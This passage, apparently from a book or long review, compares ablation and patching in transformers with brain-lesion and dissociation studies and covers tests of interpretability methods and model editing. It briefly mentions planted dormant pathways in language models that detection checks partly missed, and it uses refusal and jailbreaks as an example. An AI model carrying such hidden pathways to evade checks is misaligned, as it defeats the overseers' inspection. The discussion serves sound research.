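Ablating a component resembles the muscimol injection more than the lesion, because later components can respond to the missing signal but do not adapt to its loss over time. Self-repair happens within a single run and uses weights the model already had, so it differs from the finches' recovery. A later transformer layer in HVC's position would be just as disrupted on the thousandth prompt after the ablation as on the first.

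The main lesson of the muscimol experiments thus applies directly. A behaviour may fail after an ablation because later layers have lost a background level they rely on, even if the ablated component supplied no information that the behaviour needs. But a network researcher can restore that level without waiting for any recovery. Suppose that a neuron in HVC fires when its input exceeds 10, and that at its moment in the song it receives 7 from its neighbours and 5, on average, from Nif. Without Nif the input is only 7, and the neuron stays silent. It will fire again if its threshold falls by 5. Since

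7 > 10 − 5 is the same condition as 7 + 5 > 10,

lowering the threshold by the average lost input has exactly the same effect as supplying that average, and supplying the average is mean ablation. Zero ablation corresponds to the hours after the loss of Nif, and mean ablation to the state after this simple kind of recovery. If zeroing a head destroys a behaviour and mean ablation spares it, the head is probably permissive for that behaviour, provided that the mean does not itself convey information about the task.

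Recovery in a brain may involve more than a shift in thresholds, and the closest equivalent in a network is further training after the ablation. If the behaviour then returns, the cause is ambiguous, as it is in lesion studies. The later layers may have adjusted to a missing background level, or the model may have learned a new mechanism. Researchers could withhold practice, as in animal studies, by retraining the model on text that contains no examples of the task. Recovery would still be limited evidence against a new mechanism, because related text can teach related skills, and because the finches with silenced HVC neurons also recovered without practice. Optimal ablation is a stricter control because it trains only the constant that replaces the component, which leaves little room for a new mechanism.

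Some problems with brain lesions have no close equivalent in transformers. A lesion can cut fibres of passage, but zeroing one head's output leaves the outputs of the other heads in its layer intact. The problem reappears only if a researcher overwrites the residual stream, which carries the contributions of all earlier components, or if the code is faulty, like the program Huang found. The direction of remote effects is also easier to predict, because a change in a transformer can spread only to later layers and later tokens, whereas brain regions often send signals back to the regions that drive them.

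Network researchers' greatest advantage over neuroscientists is in recording. Otchy and colleagues operated on 11 birds and got usable data from four, and they measured only the pooled activity of neurons in a single area. A network researcher can record every later component during every ablation, so there is little reason not to check whether those components are still working in their normal range.

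Researchers still need a baseline even when recording is easy. Lesion network mapping gave misleading results where highly connected regions scored well for every disorder. Early components of a transformer have a similar advantage because almost everything later depends on them. Huang's comparison of the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers serves much the same purpose as moving the lesions to random places in the brain.

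## Whether damage is specific to one ability

To find out whether damage affects one ability in particular, neuropsychologists test the same patient on two tasks. A patient who does much worse on one task than the other shows a single dissociation. If a second patient shows the reverse pattern, the two form a double dissociation. The invented scores below are for two patients telling objects apart by sight and by touch. A healthy person would score about 95 on both tasks.

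| | By sight | By touch |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40 | 95 |
| Patient B | 90 | 45 |

Patient A's scores alone don't show that sight and touch rely on different parts of the brain. The visual task may be harder, so that mild damage to a shared system affects it first. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, quotes Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This pattern is no reason to think the brain has a separate system for each kind of word.

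Patient B's scores rule this explanation out. Suppose both tasks draw on a single resource, and losing more of it never improves a score. Patient B does better than Patient A by sight, so B must have more of the resource left. But B does worse than A by touch, so B must also have less left, which is a contradiction.

The argument requires comparing the patients with each other on each task. Suppose two tasks depend on the same system, but performance on the first withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might score 90 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a patient with severe damage might score 20 and 40. Each patient is better at a different task, but damage to a single system explains both results, since the second patient is worse at both tasks. Shallice therefore wanted each patient to score higher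 than the other on one task.

A single dissociation can still refute a theory if the patient fails the task that the theory treats as more basic. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Patient HM's case fit this theory, because he could repeat a string of digits but could not form lasting memories. The theory did not fit patient KF, who formed new long-term memories normally even though he could recall only the first of two digits shown to him.

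### Opposite deficits in one reading network

Psychologists often took a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules, parts of the mind that each serve a particular function. Plaut (1995) challenged this inference in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, using an artificial network. He sought to explain two patients with opposite reading problems. CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly but 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones.

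The network comes from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993), and Bullinaria describes its design in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The network learned to turn the letters of 40 words into patterns over 98 features of meaning, and those patterns into sounds. A layer of ten hidden units connected the letters to the meaning units. Another ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped the network settle on the right pattern. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, but no part of the network was reserved for either kind.

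Plaut found that removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words had richer patterns, which benefited more from the clean-up units, so these words depended less on the direct route from the letters.

These were the usual results, but random damage in either place sometimes produced the opposite deficit, as Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. They repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. After damage between letters and meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.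 Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced essentially only concrete deficits, so opposite deficits arose at only one of the two sites.

Malharin and colleagues count the exceptions as a double dissociation because neuropsychologists have accepted one patient of each kind as enough. But random damage should produce some exceptions. If damaged copies do worse on abstract words than on concrete words by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 16 in every 100 will do worse on concrete words (assuming a bell curve). Juola and Plunkett make this argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* and attribute the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network to the two tails of such a curve. A researcher who tries many ablations and reports the two most striking could find an apparent double dissociation in the same way.

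### What the inference was meant to establish

The two damaged places in Plaut's network contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, and Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly over whether to call them modules. He also warns that in a small network, removing a single unit can change the output so much that the unit acts as a module by itself. He and Nick Chater found that such double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, leaving only single dissociations, in which items that followed a rule survived damage better than exceptions. Avoiding the problem can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Bullinaria accepts, however, that frequent irregular items and rare regular ones can dissociate in both directions even in a large network without modules.

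Davies instead defends the method by arguing that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, were looking for the best explanation of the data and never had a rule for deducing modules from double dissociations. On this view, a counterexample shows only that another explanation is possible. This is a fair account of the more careful authors, one of whom wrote in 1968 that double dissociation was logically insufficient for the inference. But Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, had described it as what was needed for "conclusive proof", and Shallice complained that people had begun to treat such explanations almost as logical inferences.

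According to Davies, networks like Plaut's still matter because they add explanations that have to be compared with the explanation that there are separate modules. For example, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single network to form the past tense of English verbs. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of irregular ones. When they instead hid the regular ending 60% of the time during training, it got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones.

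These scores cross over as Shallice required. His argument rules out different amounts of damage to one resource as the explanation, but here the same network was damaged in two different ways. Chater concludes that each proposed link between a deficit and the structure of the mind has to be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

The same kind of test works on a language model: ablate the circuit for one task and measure performance on another. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

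For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the parts of the model by estimated patching effect and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons. They estimated the effects with both EAP-IG, the refinement of edge attribution patching mentioned earlier, and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the gradients are calculated.

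They then set each circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts. They calculated three figures:

- Consistency is the share of a single prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, minus the accuracy lost by ablating random parts from outside it, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The random set had the same number of parts and the same mix of heads and blocks.
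- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus its average loss when each of the other five circuits is ablated.

| Parts | Method | Consistency (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (points) | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
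| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but they are barely specific to one ability. With EAP-IG, for example, ablating the addition circuit hurts addition hardly more than ablating the circuit for science questions does. Comparing the circuits only with random parts would have missed this, because ablating the EAP-IG circuits did far more damage than ablating random parts. The RelP gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

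Neuron circuits are much more specific, but the neurons they contain make up only about 4% of a typical prompt's list. Indirect object identification is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani likewise found that ablating the sparse autoencoder features shared across prompts in Gemma 2 2B did not change accuracy on this task, whereas ablating each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

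The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

Part of this overlap follows from the size of the parts. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so each prompt's list contains 24 parts, and most of those EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. Two lists of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. Removing about 20 of the 26 MLP blocks also probably leaves too little of the model for damage to be selective. An average neuron circuit in the same model contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, or less than 1%. The two kinds of circuit therefore differ in both the size of their parts and how much of the model the ablation removes.

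This can't be the whole explanation, because the EAP-IG circuits in the Llama and Qwen models overlapped much less and were hardly more specific. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the start-of-text token. These shared components may do general work that every task needs.

Li and Subramani ablated only the parts that one circuit had and another lacked. Most of these ablations damaged other tasks as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was an exception, since ablating the parts exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Even heads and blocks can therefore sometimes be fairly specific to one task.

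### Looking for a language network

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localiser, a short test that compares brain activity for two kinds of material, such as sentences and lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to select units in language models, and ablating those units impaired the models on language tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlKhamissi and Tuckute's team got mixed results when they extended the method to reasoning.

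*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applies the method to 16 models and compares the selected units with random ones and with those least active during the task. Neither control tests specificity, which requires a comparison with units selected for a different ability.

Han and colleagues made that comparison, but they selected neurons by attribution patching, so they did not test the localiser's own units. They used 46 tasks from four domains that engage different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, they took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced those neurons' activations while the model did each of the other tasks.

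| Neurons selected for | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation for every pair of domains, at least on average, and the same pattern held with both zero and mean ablation. The pattern might only reflect vocabulary, since physical tasks mention materials and social ones mention feelings. To check, Han and colleagues analysed GPT-2, which represents such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the neurons for language were separate from the rest, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. The researchers also found that similarity between prompts did not fully explain the overlap between neurons. But tasks in a domain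 can also share kinds of answers, so neurons that merely raise the scores of numbers could be mistaken for arithmetic neurons.

### What a dissociation licenses

If two ablations have opposite effects on two tasks and the scores cross over, the two sets of units must contribute unequally to the two tasks. Removing different amounts of one shared resource would not explain the crossover. However, the crossover does not show that either set serves only one task or computes the answer. In Plaut's network, concrete and abstract words both used both sets of connections, so a diagram with a separate box for each kind of word would be wrong.

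One advantage of language models over patients is that a researcher can apply both ablations to the same model, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients' minds were organised in the same way before the damage.

Ablating a large component can fail to dissociate two abilities even when their mechanisms are separate. Suppose an MLP block has ten neurons that only addition needs and ten others that only grammar needs. Removing the whole block impairs both abilities, but removing either group of ten impairs only one. Two tasks that depend on the same blocks may therefore rely on largely separate mechanisms. Li and Subramani make this point against studies that treat shared parts as a sign of a shared algorithm.

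Dissociations are too easy to find when the units are very small. Shallice noted that two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, although nobody would say that each part of the field has its own module. If the important neurons differ from prompt to prompt, a researcher may likewise find some whose removal causes errors on one sum and others whose removal causes errors on another. That would be poor evidence for two mechanisms of addition. To support a claim about an ability, the units must also matter on new prompts and, preferably, on other tasks that use the ability. On average, the neurons that Han and colleagues selected matter across tasks that use the same ability, which supports a claim about formal reasoning or language better than a dissociation between two single tasks would.

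## Checks against known mechanisms, random networks and model editing

Nobody fully knows how GPT-2 Small or a rat's motor cortex works, so a wrong conclusion from an ablation can easily go unnoticed. Researchers can catch some of these errors by trying the same methods on a system they understand or on an untrained network. They can also check whether the result of one intervention predicts the result of another.

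### Removing transistors from a processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from its registers and adders down to single transistors. A simulation of 3,510 transistors reproduces it well enough to run old video games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of these (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

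They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

About 5% of the transistors were each necessary for only one game. Someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that one needed only for Donkey Kong was a "Donkey Kong transistor". If removing another transistor broke only Space Invaders, the two would form a double dissociation.

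Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. Each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding two bits, and is not reserved for a particular game. Removing it stops any game that needs that operation before the first frame. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong carries a digit in some addition while it starts up. A transistor in the carry circuit will then seem specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that also carries.

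The experiment's results also depended on the choice of replacement value. Jonas and Kording "removed" a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. This would not change the chip's behavior if the transistor needed to be on whenever its state mattered, so some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may be necessary.

### Is the processor a fair test?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between brains and a processor "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He pointed out that brains are highly redundant, so one circuit can compensate when another fails. But redundancy also makes lesions harder to interpret, so this does little to defend the method. His more serious objection is that any number of programs can run on the same chip, whereas in a brain "the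 software is the hardware". Learning can shape a group of neurons for one ability, while none of the processor's transistors was designed for Donkey Kong. A trained network is more like a brain in this respect, so a component specific to one task is less surprising in a network than in a processor.

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, agree that lesions and recordings failed to explain the chip, but they blame the way Jonas and Kording treated behaviour. The simulated games ran for ten seconds with nobody playing. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recording a complete game would have helped either, because Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study where the game's figures move, how the score changes and how the screen responds to the joystick, and only then ask which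 parts of the chip produce this behaviour.

Jonas and Kording say better tasks would have helped. If the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, lesions would have revealed more about the damaged part. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests controlling the inputs of small groups of transistors and reading their outputs. For the carry circuit of a one-bit adder, this would take only eight runs, one for each combination of the two bits and the incoming carry. The output is 1 whenever at least two of the three inputs are 1, and this rule is enough to predict the circuit's behavior in any game. Wang and colleagues similarly reversed the name and position signals separately, and they learned more about the S-inhibition heads than they could have by deleting them.

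### Networks with a known circuit

A processor differs from a transformer in many ways, so interpretability researchers have made transformers whose mechanism they know in advance. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know from the program which components perform the computation, so they can grade a method by counting the true connections it finds and the false ones it adds.

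Patching can do very well on this test. In the compiled model that Miller and colleagues examined, three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly when the type of ablation matched the circuit's definition.

Success on compiled models is only weak evidence that ablation will work on trained ones, because compiled models largely lack the features that make ablation unreliable. The compiler keeps each variable in a separate direction, which prevents most of the interactions found in GPT-2 Small. It also would not normally add a backup mechanism that the program doesn't specify.

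In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a collection of more realistic networks that they trained by gradient descent to follow a chosen program internally. During training, they patched a component from one input into a run on another, and trained the network to give the answer the program would give if the corresponding variable had changed. They also patched components outside the intended circuit and penalised any effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network. The method can also install a version of the indirect object identification circuit.

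This procedure favors methods based on patching, though, because the networks were trained to respond correctly to patches. The penalty also discourages backups outside the circuit. A harder test would include a backup that stays inactive until the main route fails. Liu and Chen came close to this when they planted dormant pathways in ordinary language models, and their checks missed some of them.

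### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. With a threshold of 5%, about 500 out of 10,000 places would pass by chance.

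Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has the same problem. In their example, they gave 300 movie reviews to a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. This works because different words produce different activations even in a random network, and the classifier learns which differences go with each kind of review.

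Intervention methods can also appear to find mechanisms in networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of toy models that found several incompatible explanations for one behaviour, even when the weights were random. They also cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for matching an algorithm to a network can succeed on random networks. Makelov and colleagues found a working "name position" direction in an MLP with random weights. These results show that a good score is not enough unless one knows what score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. They do not show that every patching experiment would succeed on a random network.

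Méloux and colleagues propose a test for this. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure on B networks with the same architecture but random weights, including the search for the best circuit or direction. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1).

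The null hypothesis is that random computation in the same architecture would produce an equally good explanation. If a circuit scores 87% and 4 of 99 random networks yield circuits that score at least as high, p is (4 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.05. If 30 do, p is 0.31, and the circuit's score is not unusual for a random network.

The test changed several conclusions in their experiments, which cover only classifiers trained on activations. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted review sentiment better than guessing, but none significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. For the locations of places, the final layers of Pythia-160M did clearly better than versions in which the researchers kept the word embeddings and randomised everything after them.

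The failure on sentiment is not strong evidence that BERT had learned nothing about it. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. A simple correction for testing 12 layers would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which no layer could reach with fewer than 239 random networks.

The test is also harder to apply to circuits. A random network gives "Mary" and "John" nearly equal logits, so a percentage of the difference between them means little. The researcher would need another score, such as how closely the circuit matches the random network's whole output. Keeping some learned parts in the random network, as in the experiment on places, makes the comparison stricter, because the method gets no credit for information those parts already supply.

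Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar". If routes A and B are each enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B can both be faithful, and both can easily beat random networks. Ablating A has a definite effect, but that effect does not establish that A is *the* mechanism. In their terms, that claim is not identifiable, because the evidence fits more than one explanation equally well.

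They recommend that researchers decide before the search which interventions' effects the explanation should predict, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. In this example, requiring the explanation to predict the effects of removing A alone and B alone would rule out both one-route circuits, because each wrongly predicts that removing its own route stops the behaviour.

### Editing facts where tracing finds them

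Model editing offers another kind of check. If a patching experiment shows where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning in 2022 to design an editing method called ROME. Their causal tracing experiments, in which they added noise to the subject, had pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, so ROME changes the weights of one such layer.

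ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory in which a key k, representing the subject, retrieves a value v, so that Wk = v. To store a new value v*, the simplest change is to add

(v* − v)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

to W, since multiplying the new matrix by k gives v + (v* − v) = v*. ROME refines this with statistics about other subjects. It works well, which seemed to support the claim about where facts are stored.

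Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that connection fact by fact. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of the same layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

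(probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before).

If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the one ROME normally uses, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The researchers then tried to predict the edit scores statistically:

| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
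|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures make the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. Nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict.

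That cannot explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals that left more room for variation. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the goals were:

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Bring back the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
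| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing, which most resembles tracing because it uses the same noisy prompt. Even there, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

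### Wrong location or different question

Tracing may not locate facts reliably, because noise can disrupt a model as well as remove information, and the result can depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. Such results tended to fall in the same broad region, but they are a poor basis for choosing a single layer.

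Hase and colleagues prefer another interpretation, that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies which activations carry the fact when the model runs, while editing tests where a change to the weights can override it. For example, suppose that layer 6 raises the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome" by 1, layer 16 raises it by 5, and nothing else affects it. The total is 6, mostly from layer 16. To make the total −4, an editor can change layer 6's contribution from 1 to −9 or layer 16's from 5 to −5. Both edits change the total by 10 and work equally well, so an edit's success doesn't show which layer contributed more before the edit.

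Removing contributions would reveal it, since deleting layer 16 leaves 1 and deleting layer 6 leaves 5. Fact erasure is a different test, because an edit may write any new value that makes "Spain" less likely instead of just deleting what a layer contributed.

The sum leaves out how later layers respond to earlier ones. Hase and colleagues admit that this is a difficulty for their explanation, because transformers usually work badly when their layers are swapped, so where information enters should matter. Still, their reading fits the evidence better. Edits succeeded at almost every layer, so an edit's success cannot show whether tracing chose the right one, which undermines the argument from ROME's success.

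### Edits at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started from an earlier finding that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B seemed to control whether the model answered truthfully. Researchers had selected those heads because classifiers could tell true answers from false ones using the heads' activations. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of activation made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same to 16 random sets of 16 heads, it often had no noticeable effect.

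In that experiment, the same activations had determined both which heads to choose and what to add to them, so the intervention may have been badly suited to the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The best edit to the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, and in many cases the best edit to random heads did too. They then tried editing single heads, using 24 chosen at random. For five of these, editing that head alone was as effective as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

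These results show that edits in many places can control truthfulness, but not that truthfulness is spread over all the heads, because an optimised edit can create a route that the model does not normally use. Edits to the selected heads were still slightly better at changing the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, so these heads may have some special role, though the edits could not establish one.

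### Later work on choosing layers

Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, traces formulas and descriptions of rules to early layers of GPT-J and instances of those rules to middle layers, then edits the two groups of layers separately.

Direct comparisons provide limited support for tracing. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the layers chosen by tracing beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Three of the gains were below half a percentage point, and the fourth, on a finer test of generalisation, was about four points. Judging from GPT-J, the last layers are probably also an easy baseline to beat.

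Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and knocking out MLPs supported the same region. Editing also worked best at that token and much worse at tokens after the subject. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them. Tracing therefore seems somewhat useful for finding the right token and the rough region, but poor for choosing the exact layer.

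### Claims that go beyond the tested prompts

An edit or ablation that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Joshi and colleagues use a classification from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate the claims that different kinds of evidence can support. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
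| Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work against new jailbreaks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse one past request | The change would have worked in that run | The same change will work on other requests |

Most ablation and patching experiments belong in the middle row. To extend their results to new prompts, a researcher needs a reason to think that whatever determines the effect will stay the same, or a way to adjust for the difference. Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate by 50 percentage points on direct requests but has no effect on requests disguised as role-play. If direct requests make up 90% of the test set, the average effect is 45 points. If they make up only 10% of requests in actual use, the average effect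 there is 5 points. A researcher who measured the two kinds separately can calculate the 5-point figure from the test results, provided that nothing else about the requests matters. The researcher can't calculate the effect on a kind of jailbreak that the test set did not contain.

The same limit applies to what a component represents. If every positive review in a dataset is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, no intervention based on those reviews can separate sentiment from topic. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say which properties varied in their data and which explanations the experiment cannot tell apart. The standard depends on the purpose. Steering a model may only require finding a group of directions that together contain a concept, whereas editing one fact requires separating it from related facts.

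Some researchers think interpretability should be judged by practical success on well-chosen tasks, without requiring a claim about the true mechanism. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to correct a fact, and choosing the layer by trial follows the same approach. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is weak evidence of success in other situations unless the test rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They mention edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They leave open whether a theory could predict in advance which prompts an edit will affect.
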